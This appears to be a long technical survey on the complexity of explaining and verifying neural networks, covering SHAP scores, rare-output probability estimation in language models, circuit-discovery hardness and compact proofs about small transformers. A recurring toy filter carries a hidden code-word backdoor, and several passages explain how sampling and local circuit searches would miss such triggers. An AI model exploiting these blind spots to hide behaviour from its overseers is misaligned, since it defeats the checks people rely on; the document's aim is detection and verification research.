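*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores on circuits that are deterministic and decomposable, the two conditions that make counting easy. Decision trees and ordered decision diagrams are special cases of these circuits. For several other kinds of classifier, computing the scores is #P-hard, and for some, even approximating them is hard. A score is an average of differences between values of v, so small relative errors in v can become large relative errors in the score.

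The scores are much easier to compute for a model's weighted sum than for its decision. In the filter's sum, d contributes 3 × (1 − ½) = 1.5 more than average, whatever the other features are. But d's effect on the decision depends on the other features, because the model compares the sum with a threshold. Bassan and colleagues found that for additive models whose features each have a short list of possible values, computing SHAP takes polynomial time for the sum but is #P-complete for the decision.

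In *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, Bertossi and León tested whether Shap scores can be computed faster by first compiling the network into a circuit. Their network had 13 yes/no inputs and one hidden layer of 13 units, and it classified areas of California as having high or low house prices. Translating it into a logical formula took 1.3 hours, and turning the formula into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Computing all scores for 100 inputs then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours using the original network as a black box. The scores were identical, and the time saved exceeded the compilation time after fewer than 20 inputs.

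However, 13 features have only 8,192 possible inputs. Given a table of the outputs, computing v(S) for every set S takes about 3¹³, or 1.6 million, additions per input, which a well-written program could do in well under a second. The 7.7 hours are therefore probably due more to the program than to the difficulty of the problem. The circuit algorithm should have an advantage on networks that have too many inputs for a table but still compile into small circuits.

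### Realistic inputs and language models

Treating features as independent can give badly misleading frequencies. A *probabilistic circuit* describes a more realistic distribution. Its inputs are probabilities for single features, and its gates either multiply their inputs or take weighted averages of them. The circuit must be decomposable, with the condition applied to products instead of AND gates, and *smooth*, meaning that all the inputs to each weighted average cover the same features.

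Suppose 99% of the filter's requests come from ordinary users and 1% from attackers, and the features are independent within each group.

| | Ordinary users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 99% | 1% |
| User has confirmed (a = 1) | 90% | 10% |
| Code word present (d = 1) | 0% | 50% |

The filter allows an unconfirmed action exactly when a = 0 and d = 1. To find how often this happens, one replaces the probabilities for b and c with 1, because either value will do, and evaluates the circuit:

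0.99 × 0.1 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0045.

So 0.45% of requests are unconfirmed actions that get through, compared with 25% if all inputs were equally likely. By the same method, 10.8% of requests are unconfirmed, which means the filter allows about 4% of unconfirmed requests (0.45 / 10.8).

One or two passes through a smooth, decomposable circuit give the exact probability of certain feature values, with or without knowledge of others. Finding the most likely values for the remaining features generally also requires the circuit to be deterministic. Even when such a circuit describes the input distribution, the probability that a separate model accepts a random input can still be hard to compute. For a perceptron, this is #P-hard because it is already #P-hard under the uniform distribution, which these circuits can represent. It takes polynomial time if the model is itself a tractable circuit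 that splits up the features in a compatible way.

A language model is also a probability distribution over texts, but not a tractable one. It easily computes the probability of the next token, but the probability that a reply will contain a certain password anywhere is the sum of the probabilities of an enormous number of possible replies.

Ctrl-G, a system that Honghua Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, pairs a language model with a tractable stand-in, a hidden Markov model trained on text sampled from the language model. A hidden Markov model is a kind of probabilistic circuit that produces text by moving between hidden states. A user writes a constraint, such as "the reply never contains this password", as a simple machine that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it. For each possible next token, Ctrl-G computes the exact probability, under the stand-in, that the finished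 text will satisfy the constraint, and multiplies the language model's probability for the token by this number. Tokens that make the constraint impossible to satisfy get probability zero, so the finished text always satisfies it.

This guarantee holds even if the stand-in imitates the language model poorly. But any estimate of how often the language model would break the constraint by itself depends on how close the imitation is, because the computation is exact only for the stand-in, a much simpler model. Rare failures are the hardest to estimate. A stand-in trained on a million sampled texts has learned almost nothing about something the language model does once in a billion texts.

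### Failures too rare to sample

The chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event at least once in N random inputs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ, or about 1 − e^(−N/10⁹).

| Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of seeing the event | 0.7 billion |
| 95% chance of seeing it | 3 billion |
| 99% chance of seeing it | 4.6 billion |
| Estimating its probability to within about 10% | 100 billion |

A model that misbehaves on one in a billion requests, and handles a billion requests a day, would misbehave about once a day, even if its developers never saw it happen in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call estimating such small probabilities *low probability estimation*. They add that rare inputs can become much more common after deployment, especially if someone deliberately chooses them.

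Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of short texts, such as strings of Spanish words, in which each token is drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens and estimated how often the model ranks each one as the most likely next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. For comparison, they also ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts.

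*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and corrects for the difference by counting each occurrence as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its new one. Suppose again that the filter's backdoor needs a 20-bit code, which a random input contains with probability 2⁻²⁰. If each bit instead has a 90% chance of being correct, about 12% of inputs contain the code. Each of these counts as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.000008, so the average over all inputs is 2⁻²⁰, the original probability.

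Importance sampling only works if one knows which inputs to sample more often. Wu and Hilton's two methods use gradients to estimate which changes to the input would raise the target token's score. Gradients may not help with a backdoor that responds only to the complete code. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but one can easily estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random.

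They therefore also tested methods that extrapolate from the model's activations. The best of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the final activations on random inputs. It splits each activation into a part along one direction that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, with the split chosen so that the two are uncorrelated. If they are also independent, any part can be combined with any remainder, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD estimates the probability from the share of combinations that produce the target token.

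Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and all three beat ordinary sampling. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Many estimates in the comparison were exactly zero, which would have made the error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark with an error measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so some of its earlier lead may have come from the adjustment. QLD tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. It treats uncorrelated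 quantities as independent, although they can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with varied copies of the survivors, and repeats. If half survive each round, thirty rounds correspond to a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Varying the copies requires a model of which activations are typical, and errors in that model caused some severe underestimates.

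The best method depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. When the two counted about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimating is presumably the worse mistake for a catastrophic failure, but QLD can still underestimate. The reference values are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

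These experiments all concern single tokens, which developers could filter out. The failures that worry people usually involve long replies or sequences of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and co-authors on complete replies to a fixed prompt. Their method steers a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give them. This measures a different frequency, because the randomness comes from the model's choice of words, not the prompt.

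### Estimates from the weights alone

Wu and Hilton's employer, the Alignment Research Center, has since focused on estimates that use a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions are true. If the conditions are independent and each holds on one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, enough to expect one occurrence of each, whereas sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸.

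The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone would have to rule this out from the network's structure, because 3 million samples would probably not reveal it if the conditions coincided on only some of the inputs.

The Center's main conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm should deduce its estimate from the network's structure, although the Center has no formal definition of this condition. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, the conjecture requires good estimates for many versions of the question,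 chosen at random after the explanation is complete. People don't need to be able to read the explanation.

The conjecture is compatible with the earlier result that some networks have no small compiled form. A compiled form must reveal whether even one input satisfies a condition, but the conjecture only requires estimates as good as those from sampling, and sampling would usually miss a single such input. The Center hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

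The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known distribution of inputs and compute an approximate distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before. The simplest version tracks only averages and overall spread. More accurate versions also track how units vary together and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. If the computed distribution for a unit is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one can calculate without running the network that the unit's chance of exceeding 6 is about one in a billion.

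For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the method needs fewer operations than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions and found similar behaviour in ReLU networks. They also tested the method on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need more than 6 million inputs to be as accurate.

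The method's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth, and at eight hidden layers its most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, despite needing fewer operations, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. In 2026 the Center launched a public contest to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

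Training creates a bigger problem. The departures from a bell curve that the method ignores are small in a random network, but training can make particular ones important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues expect this to require information about how training produced the weights. Such an algorithm is far off even for the tiny trained models in *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center. The Center would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on most of the larger models in the collection, including one with only 432 parameters.

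## Finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour

To estimate a trained network's behaviour from its weights, we have to know which parts of the network matter for that behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, look for *network circuits*. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or attention heads, that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers hope that each behaviour depends on a small subset, which is easier to study than the whole model.

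Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, wrote several versions of this search as formal queries and worked out how hard each is to answer for ReLU networks. They treat each neuron as a component and remove a neuron by setting its output to zero. Output neurons always stay in place and don't count as answers, since they would make several queries trivial.

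Suppose the toy filter is a network with two hidden neurons. Neuron p = max(0, a + b − c − 1) computes the public policy, and neuron q = max(0, d) detects the code word. The network allows an action if p + q ≥ 1.

| Query | What it asks for | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | At most u neurons that give the original output by themselves | p alone or q alone, if a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 |
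| Ablation | At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | p, if a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 |
| Clamping | At most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a value r | q fixed at 1, for any blocked action |
| Patching | At most k neurons that, with their activations copied from an input y, give y's output on every input in a set X | q, if y contains the code word and X is all blocked inputs |
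| Necessary | At most k neurons that include one from every sufficient network circuit | p and q, if a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | Yes for k = 1 and H = {p, q}, if a = b = d = 1 and c = 0 |
| Gnostic neurons | At least k neurons with activation t or more on all inputs in X and less than t on all inputs in Y | q, if X is the inputs with the code word and Y is the rest |

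Each query has a *local* version about given inputs and a *global* version about all inputs, and their answers can be very different. The component p alone gives the filter's output on every input without the code word. But p gives the wrong output on seven of the 16 possible inputs, and only p and q together are sufficient for all of them. A researcher who tested p on ordinary requests could easily conclude that the filter only implements its public policy.

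### How hard the queries are

| Query | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Sufficient and quasi-minimal (defined below), any size | P | Open |
| Number of sufficient network circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation, clamping, patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2 |
| Necessary | NP-hard, in Σ2 | NP-hard, in Σ2 |
| Robustness | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard, in Π2 |
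| Gnostic neurons | P | Open |

The local version of the sufficient query is in NP because anyone can check a proposed set of neurons by running it on the given input. The hardness proof turns the clique problem into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron outputs 1.
2. Each node of the graph has a neuron that passes on this 1.
3. Each edge has a neuron that outputs 1 only if the neurons for both of its ends do.
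4. The output neuron outputs 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active.

A clique of k nodes has k(k − 1)/2 edges. Suppose the limit u allows that many edge neurons, k node neurons, and the input and output neurons, which is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons for k = 3. A sufficient network circuit needs all those edge neurons, so it can include only k node neurons. The k nodes must therefore all be joined to each other, because otherwise there would be too few edges between them.

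The query remains hard for shallow networks. However large the graph is, the network in this proof has four layers, one input and one output, and its connections all have weight 0 or 1. Only the width of the layers grows with the graph, and the size of the network circuit depends only on k. The query is therefore W[1]-hard even if the depth, the weights and the size of the network circuit are all treated as small parameters. If both width and depth are small, one can try every subset of neurons, but then the whole network is tiny. Adolfi and colleagues used similar techniques to show that finding a sufficient reason with k features is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

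Finding a network circuit only slightly larger than the smallest one is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, or at most an arbitrarily small percentage larger.

In the global version, even checking a proposed circuit is a co-NP question, because the circuit has to agree with the full network on every input. This places the query in Σ2, like the search for a small sufficient reason. The proof of hardness starts from a formula that is an OR of several ANDs and is always true, and asks whether some k of the ANDs are enough to keep it always true. In the simple formula "u OR NOT u OR v", u and NOT u are enough. The network has a pair of neurons for each AND, and an additional neuron that blocks the output unless the circuit keeps every neuron that represents a variable, so the only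 remaining choice is which ANDs to keep.

This difference matters in practice because a program can translate the local version into a single SAT solver query in polynomial time. No such translation exists for the global version unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Some of the queries are easy. Finding gnostic neurons requires running the network on the inputs in X and Y and comparing the activations. Testing whether removing such a neuron changes the output is also fast. Robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H, because one can try every subset of H. With 20 neurons in H, trying them all takes about a million runs of the network for each input.

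### A search that needs few tests

A sufficient network circuit is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one neuron, the *breaking point*, whose removal changes the output. Its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues find one by binary search:

1. Put the neurons in some order of removal, for example with those that seem least important first.
2. Mark "remove nothing" as working and "remove everything" as failing.
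3. Test the network circuit halfway between the two marks, and move one of the marks there depending on the result.
4. Repeat until the marks are one neuron apart. Return the working network circuit, with the next neuron in the order as its breaking point.

The search takes about 20 tests for a million neurons, and in the local version each test is one run of the network. It only requires that removing everything changes the output. The search would also work for the global version, but each test would be an equivalence query, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

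The result depends heavily on the order of removal, as an example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* can illustrate. Six nodes read two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs the XOR of the nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The nodes v₂ and v₃ cancel out, and so do v₄ and v₅, so the network always outputs x₂. A network circuit is *faithful* here if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

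If the binary search removes nodes in the order v₁ to v₆, it first tests removing v₁, v₂ and v₃. This fails because the remaining nodes always output 0. Removing only v₁ also fails, so the search returns the whole network, with v₁ as the breaking point. In the opposite order, the search can remove v₆, v₅ and v₄ but not v₃ as well, so it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Neither order finds {v₁}, which is faithful by itself.

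### Four grades of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes quasi-minimality from three stronger requirements.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful network circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is a breaking point | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Every component is a breaking point | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components makes it unfaithful | {v₂, v₄} |
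| Cardinally minimal | No faithful network circuit is smaller | {v₁} |

The paper's example of quasi-minimality is the set of nodes v₁ to v₅, but this set is also locally minimal because removing any one of the five changes the output.

A greedy search can also drop components one at a time, as in the search for sufficient reasons. But a component that was essential when tested may become removable after others are dropped. Repeating the search until nothing changes gives a locally minimal network circuit after at most about n²/2 tests. This circuit may not be subset-minimal, because some components can only be removed together. For example, in the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ or v₃ alone may change the output even though removing both does not.

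This problem disappears if faithfulness is *monotone*, meaning that adding components to a faithful network circuit never makes it unfaithful. A single greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal network circuit. Faithfulness is not monotone in the XOR example, since adding v₂ to {v₁} changes the output.

Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest faithful network circuit. A set of components is *blocking* if removing it from the full network destroys faithfulness. The smallest faithful network circuit is the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set. Finding it is the hitting set problem again, which solvers can often handle in practice.

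### Why network circuits fail on new inputs

Researchers often find that a network circuit reproduces a model's behaviour on test data but not on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of circuit that common search methods can find. Their main example is ACDC, a 2023 algorithm by Conmy and co-authors that goes through a network's components and removes each one if this changes the behaviour only slightly. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it cannot solve NP-hard queries in general unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal network circuits instead. These reproduce the behaviour on the test data and contain at least one essential neuron, so they can look like the ideal result. But they may include many superfluous neurons, and they are not guaranteed to reproduce the behaviour on other inputs.

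This argument explains superfluous neurons better than it explains failures on new inputs, because even a perfect search could return a circuit that fails on new inputs. In the toy filter, for example, p is the smallest circuit sufficient for an ordinary request that the filter allows, but it misses the backdoor.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives a similar example about input features. A digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine its output on all 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are necessary over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs. Both numbers are exact minimums, so the difference can't be due to a search that missed smaller sets.

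Circuits therefore fail on new inputs mainly because researchers answered a local query when they wanted a global answer. Finding a global network circuit is Σ2-complete, which helps to explain why researchers don't simply search for one.

For given inputs, greedy methods that make repeated passes can also find a locally minimal network circuit in polynomial time, which is a stronger guarantee than quasi-minimality. The hardness results mostly concern network circuits with a size limit. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

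Adolfi and colleagues' theorems are about the hardest ReLU networks. They argue that the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons in transformers, because transformers contain blocks of the same general kind. But the theorems don't show that the search is hard for any particular trained model. The networks in the proofs are also very artificial. The one used for the global version always outputs 1, so it has no behaviour anyone would need to explain.

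Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. If many sets of neurons in a network can do the same job, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but those sets would be competing explanations of the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against trained networks being easy to search in general.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether six network circuits from earlier research preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in them, and whether they are minimal. The circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met these ideal criteria, while those discovered in transformers met them to varying degrees. This could be because the search for circuits is hard, but it could also be because some behaviours have no small network circuit.

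### Guarantees over a whole region

A compromise between a few test inputs and all possible inputs is to cover a region around the test inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this with the verifier α,β-CROWN. A network circuit now counts as faithful if its output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ. For classifiers, the output compared is the score of the correct class. The paper defines two guarantees:

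- *Input robustness*: the network circuit is faithful on every input in the region, with all other components fixed at constants such as zero.
- *Patching robustness*: the network circuit is faithful on the original inputs for all activations of the other components that some input in the region would produce.

The second guarantee is needed because a component may never output zero in normal operation. Setting it to zero could therefore disturb the network in ways that are poor evidence of the component's role.

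As in the check for non-interference, the method combines two copies into a single network. For input robustness, the full model and a copy reduced to the network circuit receive the same input, and the verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the reduced copy receives the original input while the full model receives any input from the region. Extra connections copy the activations of all components outside the network circuit from the full model to the reduced copy. With three copies combined, the verifier can check both guarantees at once.

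The experiments used four small image networks and regions around three images at a time. A greedy search removed a component only if the verifier proved that the remaining components stayed faithful. The baseline used the same search but tested each removal only on the three images themselves. The table gives average results for input robustness.

| Task | Components | Baseline size | Baseline circuits that are robust | Size with verifier | Time with verifier |
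|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Every circuit found by the search with the verifier is robust by construction. These circuits are only slightly larger than the baseline's, but the baseline took less than a second. The percentages exclude the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier timed out.

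The baseline is rather weak because it never tests a changed image. Sampling some images from the region during the search would probably have removed many of the failures, though it would not have proved the circuits robust. A failure also doesn't necessarily change the classification. On handwritten digits, 73% of the baseline's network circuits were robust when the correct class only had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up.

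For patching robustness, the baselines fixed the other components at zero or at their average activations, and 33% to 63% of the resulting network circuits were robust. The search with the verifier took 3 to 90 minutes. On handwritten digits, it found circuits with 17 neurons on average, compared with 19 or 20 for the baselines, possibly because activations from similar images disturb the output less than zeros or averages do. On CIFAR-10, however, every method kept at least 64 of the 72 filters on average, so the search hardly narrowed down where the behaviour comes from. The verifier also ran out of time on 31% of the baseline cases on CIFAR-10.

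Larger regions require larger network circuits. On handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 increased the average circuit size from 16 to 29 of the 34 neurons, and none of the baseline's circuits were robust. The behaviour may depend on most of the network over the larger region, or the verifier may have failed to prove that some unnecessary neurons were safe to remove.

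### Are the certified network circuits minimal?

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that faithfulness is monotone if a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. First, the region used for patching must contain the region used for inputs, which is easy to arrange. Second, the possible activations must be closed under combination. This means that if one input gives some components certain activations, and another input gives other components certain activations, a single input in the region must produce all of them together.

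A network violates this second condition if one of its neurons passes on the value of a neuron in the layer before, because no input can give the two neurons different activations. Most networks with several layers probably violate the condition, so a single greedy pass may not find a subset-minimal network circuit for them.

The paper compared three searches on the digit network. Binary search was the fastest but gave the largest network circuits, and greedy search gave smaller ones. The slowest method listed blocking sets of up to three neurons and computed the smallest set that shares at least one neuron with each. The network's 34 neurons give 6,579 candidate blocking sets, although the verifier can test them in parallel. If faithfulness is monotone, the size of the computed set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful network circuit. Some of the circuits from greedy search matched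 this bound, which would make them as small as possible.

The largest of the four networks has about 270,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model, and none is a transformer. In the input experiments, the greedy search took roughly 20 to 40 seconds per component. At 20 seconds each, searching a million components would take more than seven months, even if a verifier could handle a network of that size.

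### Faster methods without guarantees

For language models, researchers use methods that are much faster but prove nothing about untested inputs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, CircuitLasso, designed for the features of *sparse autoencoders*. These networks re-express a model's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features often match a recognisable concept, but there are so many that testing each possible connection by changing activations would take too much computation.

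CircuitLasso finds a circuit from activations recorded on many inputs, without intervening on the model. It uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the remaining ones identify the circuit's connections.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose correct circuits are known. The table shows the average number of wrong connections and average running time. The other two methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection affects the output.

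| Method | Wrong connections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the best of the other methods and three times as fast. About 81% of its errors were missed connections.

Yin and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 9 billion parameters, but there they only ranked the features of a single layer by their influence on a classifier. They traced connections through several layers in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model.

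One of those connections shows a weakness of relying on observation. It links a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably because the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. Changing the activation of the hunger feature and measuring the effect on the "-self" feature would test more directly whether the first influences the second.

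Methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep optimise faithfulness directly, and one has scaled to a 13-billion-parameter model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such methods offer faithfulness guarantees that CircuitLasso lacks, and they have not yet compared the two approaches experimentally. But optimising faithfulness on a dataset answers only a local query, so a circuit found this way could miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

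## Using a mechanistic explanation to shorten a proof about a model

Researchers usually test a network circuit by running it on sample inputs. A stricter test is whether knowing the circuit makes it easier to prove something about the whole model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test to small transformers by proving lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They considered an explanation good if it made the proof short and kept the bound close to the true accuracy.

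Each proof consists of a procedure that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the procedure needs. A procedure that always returns 0 gives a very short proof of a useless bound, while one that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but needs an enormous number of operations.

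### How a transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read K numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, with K = 4 in the main experiments. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no other nonlinear parts. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

The head attends more to larger numbers. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. In the sequence (20, 62, 63, 5), it gives 63 about 77% of its attention, 62 most of the rest, and the other two almost none. It then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention that number received, so 63 gets the highest score. This second step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

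The attention scores depend on the last number in the sequence and on the number attended to, so they fill a 64 × 64 table. A single pattern accounts for nearly all of the table. It rises steadily with the number attended to and does not depend on the last number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. With v possible numbers and internal vectors of length d, the number of operations grows as vᴷ⁺¹·K·d, and is about 2⁴⁷ for these models.

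A much shorter proof uses only the fact that attention computes a weighted average. The model is correct if every wrong answer scores lower than the right one. Multiplying out the average turns this into a condition on a sum with one term per position:

g(x₁) + g(x₂) + g(x₃) + g(x₄) < 0,

where g also depends on the largest number, the last number and the wrong answer in question. Suppose the condition holds for (3, 3, 40, 12) and for (9, 9, 40, 12). Then it also holds for (3, 9, 40, 12), because that sum is the average of the other two. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof assumes the worst order.) It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which takes on the order of v³K² operations. This proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

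To get below v³, the procedure cannot check every combination of three numbers. It uses the finding that the head gives little weight to small numbers, so it treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst case within each group.

Such worst-case assumptions can greatly reduce the accuracy a proof guarantees when two terms depend on the same variable. Suppose one term is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and another is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Moving the part of the second term that depends only on y into the first term before taking the minimums raises the bound to 10. Without this step, the model's guaranteed accuracy falls from 70% to 35%.

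| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check sequences with three different numbers | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Group the small numbers | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also reduce the attention table to its main pattern | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the attention scores | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

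The last column gives how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation were correct. Brute force requires one score for each of 64 outputs on each of 2²⁴ sequences.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the approach that groups small numbers. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds and left fewer dimensions unexplained. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. The bound is therefore a rough measure of how faithful the explanation is. Even for the proof type with the clearest trend, closeness to a single pattern accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bound.

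The savings grow quickly with K. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The v³ proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

For many safety queries, a bound like this is too weak. At K = 4, a guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 sequences unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. Any one of the unproved sequences could trigger a backdoor. One could run the model on all of them here, but at K = 20 there are far too many.

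### Modular addition and permutations

The max-of-K models have no ReLU units, which make up a large part of most networks. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and co-authors extended the approach to the ReLU layer of transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo p, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. These networks represent a and b as the angles ka and kb, where k is chosen so that adding p to either number changes its angle by a whole number of turns. Each ReLU unit has its own angle φ. Up to a factor, it outputs max(0, cos(θ − φ)), where θ = k(a + b)/2, and it adds this output times cos(2φ − kc) to the score of the answer c.

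With many units at evenly spaced angles, the total score is close to an integral over a full turn:

∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) · cos(2φ − kc) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo p, which is the correct answer. The layer is therefore doing numerical integration, and each unit computes the area of one rectangle under the curve. A proof can bound the error of this approximation in time proportional to the number of weights, without running every unit on every pair of numbers (12,769 pairs for p = 113).

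A proof can also help decide between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied networks trained on the same algebraic task, combining elements of a group. For example, the elements might be all the ways to reorder five objects, and combining two of them means applying one after the other. The teams published contradictory explanations that both looked valid.

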